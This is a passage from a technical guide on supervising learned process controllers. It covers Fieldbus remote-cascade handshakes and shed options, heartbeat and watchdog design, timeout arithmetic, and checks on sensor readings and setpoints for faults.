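By the time the server is running again, the temperature loop has raised the flow setpoint to 68%. The learned controller calculates that it should be 60%, so switching straight over would suddenly lower the setpoint by 8 percentage points.

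The handshake prevents this with a few status labels. The OPC Foundation's *6.8.1.3 Classic Status*, part of a standard for exchanging plant data, lists them with their codes for older devices. Together with the makers' descriptions of RCAS_OUT, they give the following sequence:

1. The flow block's target is remote cascade, because the shed left it unchanged or an operator has requested it again. RCAS_OUT carries 68% with the status "initialization request" (code C8 in hexadecimal).
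2. The learned controller's interface software copies 68% into RCAS_IN, with the status "initialization acknowledged" (C4).
3. With the acknowledgement and the matching value in place, the block changes its actual mode to remote cascade. The setpoint is still 68%.
4. The status of RCAS_OUT changes to plain good cascade (C0), and the interface can start writing new setpoints.

If the target is some other mode, the status is "not invited" (CC), and the computer has to wait. When a return gets stuck, a status that stays at C8 suggests that the computer never sent the acknowledgement. For other failures, National Instruments' *Foundation Fieldbus Operational Modes* recommends checking the block's error parameter. This might show that the device's resource block, which manages the hardware, is offline.

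The handshake matches only the first value, so the learned controller can still cause the 8-point step by writing 60% five minutes later. Engineers would miss this step if they tested only the moment of the switch. The block's own rate limits may not help, because National Instruments describes them as applying in automatic mode. Either the interface software therefore has to ramp the setpoint, or the learned controller has to output changes that the software adds to the current 68%.

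### Automatic return or waiting for an operator

With normal return, the handshake starts as soon as good values arrive again. With no return, someone has to request remote cascade first.

Suppose a faulty network link drops out every ten minutes for longer than the shed timeout. A loop with normal return switches modes twelve times an hour, and every return risks a step like the one above, whereas a loop with no return sheds once and stays with the base layer. But if a server restart makes forty loops shed with no return, an operator has to reset forty targets after a fault that lasted a few minutes.

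Normal return is reasonable for a conventional optimizer on an unreliable network, but no return is probably the better default for a learned controller. The handshake checks only that the values are recent, carry a good status and start from the right number. A policy that a checking program has just shed for writing absurd setpoints can meet all of these conditions a minute later.

A compromise is to leave the blocks on normal return but have the interface software withhold the acknowledgement until certain conditions hold, such as ten minutes of sensible recommendations. Until then, the blocks stay in their fallback mode. The software that sends the acknowledgement has to be separate from the learned controller, because otherwise a faulty controller could trigger its own return.

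### What setpoint tracking discards

Many PID blocks can make the setpoint follow the measurement while the loop is in manual. When the loop returns to automatic, the error is zero, so it does not cause the valve to move.

The drawback is that the loop loses its old setpoint. Suppose the heated tank is at 60 °C when an operator switches the loop to manual and fixes the valve at 30% for maintenance. The tank cools to 50 °C and the setpoint follows it down. When the operator switches back to automatic, the loop holds 50 °C. Rosemount bases its deviation alarms on the difference between setpoint and measurement, which is now zero, so no deviation alarm sounds even though the tank is ten degrees too cold.

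Without tracking, the setpoint stays at 60 °C. If the block presets its integral correctly, the valve starts from 30% and gradually brings the tank back up. The temperature moves more, but the operator usually wants that. Setpoint tracking makes more sense for a loop that has no regular target, or after a long outage when the old setpoint may no longer be safe.

Restarts can have a similar effect. When the output block of the valve positioner in GE Energy's *Ge Fvp110* powers up, it sets its setpoint to its process value and its output to the position reading, unless an engineer has configured a fault value. This prevents a sudden movement but also replaces the setpoint from before the power cut.

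National Instruments lists an alternative in which the setpoint follows the retained target's input instead of the measurement. If remote cascade is still in the target field, a loop in manual keeps copying RCAS_IN to its setpoint. This preserves the supervisor's setpoint through a short interruption. But after a shed for bad commands, it preserves the bad command, and the loop would act on it as soon as someone selected automatic.

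### When a middle loop leaves cascade

In a longer chain, a purity loop sets the temperature setpoint, the temperature loop sets the flow setpoint, and the flow loop moves the valve. The learned controller writes the purity setpoint at the top.

An operator now switches the temperature loop from cascade to automatic, with its setpoint at 85 °C. The flow loop below it is unaffected because it still receives its setpoint from the temperature loop. The output of the purity loop above it no longer has any effect. The purity block goes into IMan, and its output copies the temperature loop's 85 °C setpoint. If the operator had chosen manual instead, the flow loop would still be in cascade but would follow a fixed setpoint.

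The learned controller can fail to detect this. It keeps writing a purity setpoint every few minutes, so the shed timer never runs out, and the purity block's target mode is still remote cascade, but the setpoints have no effect. If the learned controller responds to the lack of progress by repeatedly raising the purity setpoint, it winds up much as a PID integral does, and its last setpoint could be far from a sensible value when the operator reconnects the chain.

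Connected blocks can identify a neighbour's change of mode or status, as *Block Modes* describes for a valve positioner. Holobloc, a reference on function-block design, describes a cascade in which the lower block passes its windup status to the block above. The learned controller's software has to read the purity block's actual mode at every step and stop acting on its own recommendations when that mode isn't remote cascade.

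The blocks reconnect from the bottom up. The temperature block requests initialization, the purity block supplies a matching 85 °C, and the temperature block enters cascade. Only then can the purity block leave IMan and return to remote cascade. A bad flow measurement disconnects more of the chain, because the flow block drops to manual and both blocks above it go into IMan.

Another pair of options lets Yokogawa's block respond to a bad measurement or a bad cascade input by adding an "initiate fault state" status to its output. The valve's output block may then hold its position or move to a preset value, as configured. If that preset is fully closed, losing an upstream signal stops the steam, which is closer to a trip than a handback. Before commissioning a learned controller, an engineer should check which blocks have these options turned on.

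### When a supervisor loses one of several loops

Many learned controllers write to several loops at once. Suppose one sets both the steam and the cold feed to a heated tank. Raising the steam by six points warms the tank by 6 degrees, and the same increase in feed cools it as much. The controller raises both together to increase production at a constant temperature.

The feed loop then drops to manual because of a bad flow measurement, while the steam loop stays in remote cascade. The learned controller raises both setpoints as planned, but only the steam flow responds, and the tank temperature rises toward a value 6 degrees too high. Later setpoint writes may correct this if the policy still works when the feed flow doesn't respond to its setpoint.

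In Fieldbus, shed options belong to individual blocks, so losing the feed loop has no effect on the steam loop's mode. An engineer therefore has to decide whether the supervisor continues with the remaining loops or sheds all of them, and then program that decision.

A supervisor with an explicit model can often keep running when it can no longer adjust the feed. It treats the feed as fixed, recalculates using only steam, and holds the temperature while giving up the extra production. With one adjustment left, it can hold only one independent target, so someone has to rank the targets beforehand.

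A trained policy is less flexible. Its weights encode how steam and feed move together, and ignoring its feed output doesn't change its steam output. It could continue safely only if its training included periods with a fixed feed and its inputs show which loops are available. With ten loops, there are 1,022 ways to lose some but not all of them, so testing every combination is impractical.

Shedding every loop avoids untested combinations, but it means one sticking valve removes the learned controller from the whole plant and ten loops switch to conventional control at once. A sensible compromise is to group loops that compensate for each other and shed them together. If the feed loop shed, the steam loop would too, but an unrelated cooling system could stay under the learned controller. For a learned controller, it seems best to shed every loop by default and to shed only some of them when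 someone has tested that group.

Grouped loops also need the same timeout and return settings. SHED_RCAS is set separately in each device, so two loops in different devices could shed minutes apart. If the steam loop has normal return and the feed loop has no return, a short network fault sheds both, but only the steam loop returns to the learned controller. The interface software can prevent this by sending no acknowledgements until every loop in the group has requested initialization.

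## Heartbeats, watchdogs and how long to wait

When the server in the steam example crashed, a timer in the valve's own electronics ran out and the flow loop dropped to cascade. A computer that stops sending values is easier to handle than one that keeps sending them after the learned controller has stopped working. An engineer also has to decide how long to wait without new values before shedding.

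### Building the heartbeat

A heartbeat is a value that the supervisory controller changes at regular intervals. Each change restarts the watchdog, a timer in the DCS. If the timer reaches the shed timeout, the DCS sheds the supervisor.

The simplest heartbeat is a toggling bit. The *Actuator Agent* documentation describes one for VOLTTRON, a software platform for controlling building equipment. VOLTTRON alternates a point on each device between 1 and 0, every 60 seconds by default. If the alternation stops, the device should ideally override VOLTTRON's last commands and return to its normal operation.

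A heartbeat bit has only two values, so it can change twice between reads and appear unchanged. If it toggles every minute and the DCS reads it every two minutes, the DCS reads the same value each time and sheds a healthy supervisor. A counter avoids this, and a jump from 417 to 420 shows that two beats were missed. If the counter rolls over from 9999 to 1, 0 can be reserved for a software restart. The DCS should check that the count has changed, not that it has increased, or it will shed the supervisor at every rollover.

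In many designs, the DCS also copies the count to a second tag, and the supervisor reads this echo back. The echo helps when the connection still carries writes but no longer carries reads. The heartbeats then arrive on time, so the watchdog never runs out, even though the learned controller is working from the last measurements it received. The supervisor's software can detect the fault because the echo stays at, say, 417 after the supervisor has sent 420. The software should then stop the heartbeat so that the watchdog runs out and the DCS sheds the supervisor.

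In a neater version, the DCS generates the count and the supervisor returns each number with its setpoints. If the DCS sends 417 and gets 417 back, the path works in both directions. The DCS also records when it sent 417, so it can tell how old the supervisor's data is without comparing the two systems' clocks.

### Where the timer runs

The timer has to run in the base layer. A timer on the supervisor's server would stop if the server stopped, and its shed command would never reach the plant if the network failed.

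Honeywell's *Advanced Process Manager Control Functions and Algorithms* (2003) describes a typical arrangement. If the supervisor doesn't update a loop's setpoint within the number of seconds an engineer has chosen (SHEDTIME), the process controller itself switches the loop to a preset backup mode.

Here, as with the SHED_RCAS timer in Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual*, the setpoint write is the heartbeat. This works well unless the supervisor's software writes only when a value changes, as some interface software does to save traffic. If the setpoint stays constant, such a supervisor sends nothing, and the base layer times out and takes back control. The supervisor therefore has to rewrite the setpoint every cycle, and somebody should test that the device counts a repeated value as an update.

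Some older controllers have a communications timer that restarts on any contact from the host computer. A screen that polls the controller for trend data could keep the timer from running out.

A forum question, *volttron actuator agent rpc revert not working*, illustrates why the release shouldn't depend on the supervisor either. In BACnet, a building-automation protocol, every command has a priority, and the lowest number wins. The user's program wrote a 2 to some heating and cooling controls at priority 10, then called the function that should have removed it. The program logged a success, but a scanning tool showed the 2 still in place. The building's own system writes 1 for occupied and 2 for unoccupied at priority 12, so the leftover 2 would presumably keep the equipment in its unoccupied setting after people arrived.

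That program was running and had sent the command to release control. But a crashed server sends nothing, so logic in the base layer has to clear the supervisor's commands or stop acting on them.

### When the heartbeat continues but the control has stopped

Programmers often send the heartbeat from its own timer, separate from the control calculation. VOLTTRON's heartbeat shows that the platform is running, but a different program on the platform may be choosing the setpoints. The heartbeat continues if that program crashes, or if a higher-priority task takes over the device and the program's writes fail with an error.

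*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for hotel cooling with a similar split. One program keeps the five-minute clock, calls the forecaster and the valve policy as separate services, and is the only one that communicates with the building management system. During testing, 78 of 104 units were marked active while their command was null, a fault that anyone monitoring only the status tag would have missed. The tests caught it before it reached production. The controller has so far run only in shadow, meaning that its advice is logged but not acted on.

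A learned controller can also restart with the wrong weights. If the stored weights don't fit the network's architecture, poorly written software might initialize the network from scratch. The controller would then produce meaningless output on time in every cycle. Ali and colleagues warn that such a learner "serves noise while appearing healthy", so their service does not start if the architectures don't match.

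Stalled optimizers are a more ordinary problem. Suppose the optimizer for the buffer tank hangs just after setting the inflow to 12, and the interface software resends that value every five minutes. Every write arrives on time with a good status while the tank fills and overflows. The DCS can't shed on repeated values alone, because a healthy controller also sends repeated values when the plant is steady.

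Stale data can be even harder to spot, because good software is supposed to tolerate missing readings. The hotel forecaster fills in missing sensor readings from the same unit's daily pattern over about three days. This is sensible for one lost reading, but if the whole sensor feed failed at noon, the forecaster could go on supplying plausible afternoon temperatures.

### Tying the beat to a finished calculation

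The remedy is to advance the counter only at the end of a successful cycle, after the software has confirmed that:

1. the measurements came with a new count from the DCS
2. the controller computed a new answer from them, with a real number for every setpoint
3. the new setpoints reached the DCS, which the software checks by reading them back.

If any step hangs, the heartbeat stops by itself. The second condition also covers a calculation that ends without an answer. Luo and colleagues found in their live trials with Trane that some combinations of constraints left no permitted action. The counter shouldn't advance in that case, even though the program ran correctly. A separate check determines whether a setpoint makes sense for the plant.

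The drawback is speed, because a supervisor that calculates every five minutes can then send a heartbeat only every five minutes. The interval also varies. The controller in the Trane trials had up to one minute to reach a decision from fresh observations. If one write goes out at the start of its cycle and the next goes out a minute into its own, they are six minutes apart even though nothing is wrong. A 300-second timeout would therefore remove a healthy controller from control, and tolerating a single lost write requires a timeout of just over 11 minutes.

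Sending both signals is better. A beat every minute shows that the link works, and each beat carries the number of the last completed calculation. The DCS runs two timers, for example three minutes for the beat and 11 minutes for the calculation number. A dead link then causes a shed within three minutes, and a stalled optimizer causes one within 11 minutes.

### How many missed beats?

A short timeout causes nuisance sheds, which remove a supervisor that could have continued without harm. With one beat a minute there are 1,440 beats a day. If each has an independent probability *p* of going missing, shedding after *k* misses in a row gives about

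$$1440\,p^k$$

nuisance sheds a day. At a 1% loss rate, shedding on a single miss gives about 14 a day. Two consecutive misses give one a week, and three give one in about 700 days.

Each extra missed heartbeat adds a minute in which the plant runs on its last setpoints with no supervisor. This matters very little for a supervisor that writes every five minutes, because a three-minute timeout can expire before the next write is due. Three minutes is too long for a controller that moves valves directly every few seconds, so it needs more frequent heartbeats and a timeout in seconds.

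Waiting for three misses takes two minutes longer and cuts nuisance sheds by a factor of 10,000, to one in 700 days for a single timer. If forty loops have separate timers that lose messages independently, there will be one every two and a half weeks somewhere in the plant.

### Lost beats come in bursts

The formula multiplies 1% by itself, which is valid only if losing one beat doesn't make losing the next more likely. On networks, it usually does. Most modern connections resend a lost packet within seconds, so a beat that never arrives usually means a larger problem, such as a rebooting switch or an overloaded server, that is often still there a minute later.

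Suppose the overall loss rate is still 1%, but after one missing beat the next is missing half the time. The average burst is then two beats long, so the 14.4 lost beats a day occur in 7.2 bursts. Half of those bursts last at least two beats and a quarter last at least three.

| Shed after | Nuisance sheds, independent losses | Nuisance sheds, losses in bursts | Longest wait after the last beat |
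|---|---|---|---|
| 1 miss | 14 a day | 7 a day | 1 minute |
| 2 misses | 1 a week | 3.6 a day | 2 minutes |
| 3 misses | 1 in 700 days | 1.8 a day | 3 minutes |
| 7 misses | Practically none | 1 in 9 days | 7 minutes |

With bursts, the three-miss rule gives almost two nuisance sheds a day, over a thousand times as many as the simple calculation gives. The 50% is an assumption, but even 10% would make the rate about ninety times that of the simple calculation.

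Whether an outage trips the timeout depends on how long it lasts, so sending beats more often doesn't help. If a switch takes four minutes to reboot, it blocks four beats at one a minute or 24 at one every ten seconds, and a three-minute timeout runs out in both cases.

In *kepserverex question*, a post on a user forum, someone at a plant describes a thunderstorm that disrupted the link between a communications server and the DCS. The plant lost contact with some secondary equipment, and the user asks how to add a watchdog alarm. Only some of the connections failed, so a heartbeat on a surviving one would have continued as normal. The heartbeat therefore has to take the same route as the setpoints, and a supervisor that uses several routes needs a heartbeat on each.

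The practical way to choose a timeout is to run the heartbeat for several weeks with the shed action disconnected and record every gap. The timeout should be longer than all but the rarest gaps, if the plant can safely wait that long.

A few weeks of records are too short to confirm a rate of one nuisance shed in 700 days, and so are the published trials. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* found that only seven of the studies it surveyed (14%) ran continuously in a real building for more than 12 months, and none for more than 24. Showing that rate with 95% confidence would take about 2,100 days, or nearly six years, without a nuisance shed.

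### Cloud servers, local servers and OPC

A cloud-hosted controller depends on the site's internet connection as well as its own servers. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe one that Google used for its data centres. Every five minutes it took a snapshot of the cooling system and sent actions back for the local control system to verify. They list local backup rules and "constant communication" with the plant among its safety mechanisms, but don't mention a timeout. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck*, the company's account of its own product, describes a cloud service that writes setpoints directly to the building management system at a site in Pennsylvania.

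*Control of Renewable Energy Communities using AI and Real-World Data* (2025) recommends falling back to rule-based control or operator-defined setpoints after "prolonged communication failures", but doesn't specify how long that is. Timeout values are hard to find. VOLTTRON's 60 seconds is the interval between heartbeats, and the device's own logic determines how many missed beats to tolerate. Honeywell lets the engineer set the timeout, and a setting of zero disables shedding. For a supervisor on a five-minute cycle, the arithmetic above suggests a timeout of about 11 minutes for the calculation and perhaps three to seven minutes for the link.

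Cloud systems often have a small gateway computer on site. If the gateway generates the heartbeat, the beats continue after the internet connection fails, so the cloud calculation itself has to produce the count.

Moving the controller on site means it no longer depends on the internet, but other things can still stop it. The hotel controller runs on a gateway with 15 GB of memory, which it shares with other software. A decision takes less than 0.2 seconds, so there is normally plenty of time. The gateway also retrains the policy every night from 02:00, and a full run takes about 45 minutes. Ali and colleagues run this job at reduced priority, but a memory shortage could still stop the policy and the program that calls it at the same time.

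An engineer could go further and run the supervisor inside the plant's own programmable controller, with no network in between. But a calculation that takes too long can trip the processor's internal watchdog, which would stop the supervisor and any control loops in the same task.

Most learned controllers reach the DCS through an OPC server, a program that translates between the equipment and other software and keeps a copy of the latest values. A poorly configured server may keep supplying old values with a good status after it loses its link to the DCS. OPC UA, the current version of the standard, can report values only when they change and send keep-alive messages in between. These messages show that the server is running, but not that it can still reach the DCS. If the DCS changes a counter every minute, the controller can tell that the data is old when the counter stops.

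### Restarts, standby servers and clocks

The first version of the hotel controller took 112 seconds to start because it had to rebuild a large index for its 104 units; the second version starts in seconds. If someone restarts a controller as slow as the first version just before a beat is due, and it sends the next beat as soon as it is ready, the gap between beats is 172 seconds, which leaves 8 seconds of a three-minute timeout.

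Before a planned restart, it is safer to shed the loop deliberately, at a time that suits the operators, than to disable the watchdog temporarily. If someone sets Honeywell's SHEDTIME to zero and forgets to change it back, the loop has no protection the next time the server crashes.

A controller that restarts within the timeout never triggers the watchdog, even if it has lost its memory or loaded the wrong model. The DCS can catch these restarts by shedding whenever the counter shows its reserved value of 0.

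Redundant servers add another delay, and the timeout has to cover the whole takeover, or the second server adds very little. If the standby server waits two minutes before taking over and needs two more for its first calculation, a three-minute timeout sheds the loops a minute before the standby server is ready.

If the link between the two servers breaks while both can still reach the DCS, both may start writing setpoints. The heartbeat looks healthy while the setpoints alternate between the two servers' values. To prevent this, each server should send an identification number with its heartbeat, and the DCS should accept setpoints from only one of them.

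Clock faults matter wherever software compares timestamps. Suppose it is 12:10, the latest measurements are from 12:05, and the server's clock is four minutes slow. The server calculates an age of one minute and accepts data that is five minutes old. If the clock is fast, fresh data looks stale and the heartbeat stops unnecessarily. Time zones can cause larger errors. VOLTTRON lets programs reserve equipment for set periods and interprets a request without a time zone as local time, so a program that sends UTC times without specifying the zone could reserve the equipment hours too early or too late. A watchdog that counts the seconds since the last change avoids these errors because it doesn't use the time of day.

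## Checking measurements and commands for values that should trigger a shed

A heartbeat tied to a finished calculation shows that the learned controller read fresh data and produced an answer, but the data or the answer can still be wrong. Detecting these errors requires separate checks on the measurements the controller reads and the setpoints it writes.

Checks on measurements and checks on commands lead to different responses. Suppose the heated tank's thermometer fails and reads 0 °C, and the learned controller asks for 90 °C. A limit on the command might cut this to 70 °C, and the tank would stay at 70 °C with every command inside its limits. A check on the measurement would find the failed thermometer, and the controller might be able to carry on without it. But if the measurements are sound and the command is still unreasonable, the fault is in the controller, and the only remedy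 is to shed it.

### Four tests on a single reading

In the table, *y<sub>k</sub>* is the latest reading, Δ*t* is the time since the previous one, and *q* is the signal status. *s<sub>w</sub>*² is the variance of the readings over a recent window, and *s*<sub>0</sub>² is the normal variance for a window of that length.

| Test | A reading fails if | Setting the threshold | Typical false alarm | Fault it misses |
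|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | $y_k < L$ or $y_k > H$ | The widest values a healthy plant can reach, start-ups included | A start-up or an unusually hot day | A wrong value inside the limits |
| Rate of change | $\lvert y_k - y_{k-1}\rvert / \Delta t > R$ | The fastest change the equipment can cause, plus noise | The first reading after a recalibration | Slow drift |
| Frozen value | $s_w^2 / s_0^2 < r$ | Below the lowest ratio in healthy records | A steady plant with coarse rounding | A dead sensor whose electronics still produce noise |
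| Status | $q \neq$ good | Decide for each input whether "uncertain" counts as a failure | An accurate reading beyond the configured range | Any fault that the transmitter's self-test doesn't cover |

The range test needs two pairs of limits. The outer pair depends on the instrument. Many transmitters send a current of 4 to 20 milliamps, and a control system can treat anything more than a few percent outside that band as bad, as Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) explains. The inner pair covers the values the plant can plausibly reach. The tank stands in a 20 °C room, so a reading of 5 °C is almost certainly wrong even though the thermometer can measure it.

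When a reading fails a check, it's safer for a controller to reject it than to clip it to a physical range. The hotel system that Ali and colleagues built clips temperatures before they reach its forecaster. This limits the damage, but it also turns a nonsensical value into an extreme one that looks real. A controller that received such a value could cool a room that isn't hot.

For the rate test, suppose the tank has a time constant of 30 minutes. Opening the valve from 40% to 100% would eventually raise the temperature by 60 °C, so the fastest possible rise is 60/30 = 2 °C a minute, and a threshold of 3 °C a minute leaves room for noise. A common mistake is to compare each new reading with the last accepted one without dividing by the elapsed time. After a genuine jump, this test rejects every later reading too.

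These tests help only against the faults they are designed for. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated a ventilation controller for 20 zones with drifting sensors and missing readings, and compared its decisions with those of a controller that could read the true CO<sub>2</sub> level. With raw sensor readings, 2.59% of decisions differed. Adding range and jump tests changed this to 2.60%, because neither test can detect slow drift. Taking the median of the last three readings raised it to 6.31%, because it delayed every response around the switching threshold. The effect on air quality, energy and comfort was tiny in every case, but small control errors matter little for CO<sub>2</sub> in a room, and the data were entirely synthetic.

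### A worked frozen-value test

The obvious way to find a frozen sensor is to look for readings that don't change. AVEVA's *Frozen check* (2024), part of the documentation for a data-validation product, describes a test that uses the latest value, the value *n* scans earlier and a percentage tolerance. This kind of test is prone to false alarms when the plant is steady and readings are coarsely rounded.

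Suppose the DCS reads the tank thermometer once a minute and rounds it to 0.1 °C. The true temperature is 60.00 °C, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.02 °C. The rounded reading changes only if the noise exceeds 0.05 °C, which is 2.5 standard deviations and happens in 1.2% of samples. Ten readings in a row would show 60.0 about 88% of the time. Even four hours of identical readings would occur 5% of the time.

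Over four hours, however, conditions in a real plant usually change for other reasons, such as colder feed water. An engineer can therefore divide a few weeks of healthy records into four-hour windows and calculate the variance of each. Suppose the normal variance is 0.04 °C² and the lowest variance in any window is 0.004 °C². With *r* = 0.05, the test flags the sensor when its variance falls below 0.002 °C², half the lowest healthy value.

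The drawback is a delay of roughly 3 hours and 48 minutes. After the sensor freezes, the window still contains older, healthy readings, so the variance falls below 5% of normal only when about 95% of the readings in the window are frozen.

A control loop can do a lot of harm before the variance test fires. If the thermometer freezes at 59.8 °C, the loop keeps correcting for a 0.2-degree error that never goes away. With a gain of 5% per degree and an integral time of 10 minutes, the valve opens by 0.1 percentage points a minute. By the time the test fires, the valve has opened by almost 23 percentage points and the tank is heading for 83 °C.

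A second test can check whether the reading responds to the valve. If the valve has moved 3 points, the tank should end up 3 degrees warmer, so an unchanged reading is suspicious. This test takes half an hour, plus some time for the tank to respond. Neither test helps much if the sensor freezes at exactly 60.0 °C, because the error is then zero and the valve doesn't move. The fault appears only when someone changes the setpoint and the reading doesn't follow.

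The variance ratio can also reveal excessive noise. AIChE's *Troubleshooting Process Control Problems* (2020) lists large high-frequency noise as a sign of a faulty instrument, along with a value stuck at one end of its scale and flat stretches broken by jumps. It recommends checking for these signs with the loop in manual and the valve at a constant opening, so that the controller's movements don't affect the readings.

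### Good, uncertain and bad

Each measurement has a status label of good, uncertain or bad. Good means the device found no problem, and bad means the value should not be used. Uncertain covers everything in between and causes the most confusion. According to Control, newer devices mark a reading uncertain as soon as it exceeds its configured range, even if the sensor is still measuring accurately. A setting called "use uncertain as good" determines whether a PID block accepts such a reading.

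When software calculates a value from several measurements, the result should get the worst status among the inputs it requires. A heat flow calculated from a flow and two temperatures is bad if any of the three is bad. An average of six temperatures is still usable if one is bad, but the software has to leave the bad value out and should probably mark the result uncertain.

The status labels attached to measurements are easily lost. A custom calculation that copies only the number gives its result a good status by default. Machine-learning software typically takes an array of plain numbers, so the labels disappear unless someone passes them as extra inputs or checks them first. Missing values cause similar problems. Ali and colleagues report that filling short gaps with the median instead of zero was one of several data-handling choices that materially changed their results.

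Soft sensors, which estimate a quantity from other measurements, need the strictest rules because their output looks healthy whatever goes in. Qi, Shukeir and Kadali, in *Model Predictive Control of Once Through Steam Generator Steam Quality*, describe one at an oil-sands plant run by Suncor. Water flows through a boiler in six parallel passes, and soft sensors estimate what fraction of each pass has turned to steam. Laboratory samples correct the estimates every six hours. A soft sensor's status turns bad in any of these cases:

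- one of its inputs has a bad status
- an input is outside the range of the data used to build the model
- no laboratory result has arrived for 10 hours.

These rules still missed a fault in which the temperature readings on the passes drifted over three days. One steam estimate moved by 2 percentage points, while the laboratory samples showed no such change. That estimate's ordinary error has a standard deviation of 1.09 points, so a single sample would hardly have exposed the problem. The engineers recognized the drift because the temperature of saturated steam depends only on its pressure, and the pressure had stayed the same.

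Comparing the six temperatures with one another wouldn't have helped either, because they all drifted together by similar amounts. Qi and colleagues took advantage of this by controlling the difference between each pass and the average, which cut the drift's effect to less than half a point.

### Comparing sensors with each other

Qin and Badgwell surveyed commercial predictive controllers in 2003 and found that most detected only complete sensor failures. Bias or drift within the normal limits generally went undetected.

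When two sensors measure the same quantity, a simple test is whether they differ by more than about three standard deviations of their normal difference. A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, so critical measurements often have three, and the controller uses the middle value. Pharma Manufacturing's *Don't Drift out of Control* proposes using only two instruments, of different types, plotting their disagreement on a control chart, and identifying the drifting one from the change in its standard deviation. Instruments of different types are also less likely to fail in the same way.

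Most plants don't have spare sensors everywhere, so measurements have to be compared with a model's predictions. The residual is the measured value minus the value the model predicts from other measurements. Residuals are especially useful in closed loops, where the controller's corrections hide a sensor's bias. If the tank thermometer reads 2 degrees high, the loop cools the tank until the reading returns to 60 °C. The true temperature is then 58 °C, and the only sign of the error is that the valve is at 38% instead of 40%.

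*BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) tested this idea on a year of simulated data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. For each temperature sensor in an air-handling unit, a model learned to predict the reading from the other signals. The software averaged the prediction errors over each day and flagged any day more than three standard deviations above normal. When the supply-air thermometer read 2 °C too high, the software caught 83% of the faulty days, and at 4 °C too high it caught 98%. It caught every faulty day when the thermometer read too low, and it raised no false alarms. A conventional energy-balance check did no better than chance.

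The results are less certain than they look. When the researchers retrained the models with ten different random seeds, detection of the mildest fault ranged from 78% to 100%. The published percentages suggest a test period of 60 days, and with no false alarms in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about one every three weeks. When a sensor read 2 °C too high or too low, the method also ranked a neighbouring sensor as the most suspicious. Software that automatically replaced the top-ranked sensor would have discarded a good reading and kept the biased one.

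*Indoor thermal comfort management* (2025) reports an average sensitivity of 0.9972 for heating and cooling faults, based on 500 simulated events per fault type. It cites 0.86 to 0.996 from other studies, though those used different data. Sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms, which are often why people switch a check off. For example, if a learned controller has 200 inputs and tests each one against a three-standard-deviation limit every five minutes, ordinary noise causes about 156 false alarms a day. Requiring three failed tests in a row would cut this to less than one every two years if the errors were independent, but sensor noise, like lost heartbeats, tends to come in bursts.

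*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* points out that all these methods need other sensors that carry overlapping information. A daily score also comes too late to trigger a shed within minutes, so it is better suited to deciding whether the learned controller should run the next day.

### Impossible combinations

A policy responds to all its inputs together, so it can go wrong even when each input passes its own tests. While the hotel controller ran in shadow, Ali and colleagues found that the fan was off in 23% of the fan-coil readings, although the training data recorded the fans as always on. An open chilled-water valve and a stopped fan are each ordinary, but together they provide very little cooling, and the policy had not been trained on that combination.

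Where the physics is known, a balance is the best check. If 12 cubic metres an hour flow into a buffer tank and 10 flow out, the volume in the tank has to rise by 2 cubic metres an hour. If the level reading is flat, at least one of the three measurements is wrong, or the tank is leaking. Data reconciliation extends this check to a whole plant section by adjusting the measurements until the material and energy balances close. An article in *Control* on measurement noise recommends data reconciliation for systematic bias, which filtering doesn't correct.

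Where nobody can write down the rule, software can measure how unusual a combination is compared with the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the inputs normally move together. For two inputs, with *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> the number of standard deviations each is from its mean and ρ their correlation, it is

$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

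When two neighbouring temperatures have a correlation of 0.95, *d*² is an unremarkable 4.1 if both are two standard deviations high, but 160 if one is two high and the other two low. For normally distributed data, only one healthy reading in a thousand would exceed 13.8. A range test set at three standard deviations would pass both temperatures in either case.

An unusual combination may come from a fault, but a new product or a heatwave can also produce one. In either case, the policy is working outside the conditions it was trained on, which may be reason enough to limit it. Qin and Badgwell describe a commercial controller, Aspen Target, that combines a linear model with a neural network and calculates a confidence index for the network. When the index is low, the software gradually switches off the network's contribution and relies on the linear model.

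### Drift that the policy has learned to live with

Some learned controllers adapt to a changing plant. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a recurrent policy that infers hidden building dynamics from its recent history. This normally helps, but slow sensor drift can look just like a gradual change in the building.

Suppose the tank thermometer drifts until it reads 2 degrees high. A policy that also receives product quality data might learn to write a setpoint of 62 °C, which keeps the tank at a true 60 °C. Production is fine and no alarm sounds, so nobody notices the fault. Then the learned controller sheds for an unrelated reason, the base layer returns to its usual setpoint of 60 °C without the policy's correction, and the tank cools to a true 58 °C.

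Models that keep learning are poor detectors of slow sensor drift. The hotel forecaster updates itself every five minutes, and Ali and colleagues limit how far one corrupt reading can move its weights. After three recorded spikes of 3 to 5 °C, it settled within one to nine cycles. But when a sensor drifts by a tenth of a degree a week, no single reading looks corrupt, so the forecaster would probably learn the drift as normal and the residual would stay small. The comparison therefore needs a second model, trained on a period that someone has confirmed as healthy and not updated afterwards. Plotting the average difference between the learned controller's setpoints and those the base layer would have used also helps. A difference that grows for weeks without an explanation is worth a calibration check.

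### Checks on what the controller writes

The same tests apply to commands, but the thresholds come from what the plant can tolerate. The checks should run outside the learned controller, ideally in the DCS. Every setpoint needs range limits, and any value that isn't a finite number fails immediately. A frozen command is harder to judge because a constant setpoint is normal when the plant is steady. It becomes suspicious when the controller's inputs have changed a lot and the setpoint hasn't changed at all.

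The hotel system limits changes in a valve command to 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle. It measures each change from the last command executed, whatever its source, so the limit still works after an operator has intervened. But a rate limit only slows a bad command down. If the policy wrongly calls for a fully open valve, the command can still go from 40% to 100% in six cycles, or half an hour. The software should therefore count how often the limit takes effect and shed the controller if it does so in, say, three consecutive cycles. In shadow mode, the hotel policy's moves averaged 5.6 points and rarely reached the limit, so repeated hits would be a useful warning sign in that system.

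Small setpoint changes can also add up to a large one, as they did in Rosenthal's distillation simulations. A limit on the size of each change doesn't catch this, but a limit on the total distance from a fixed reference setpoint would.

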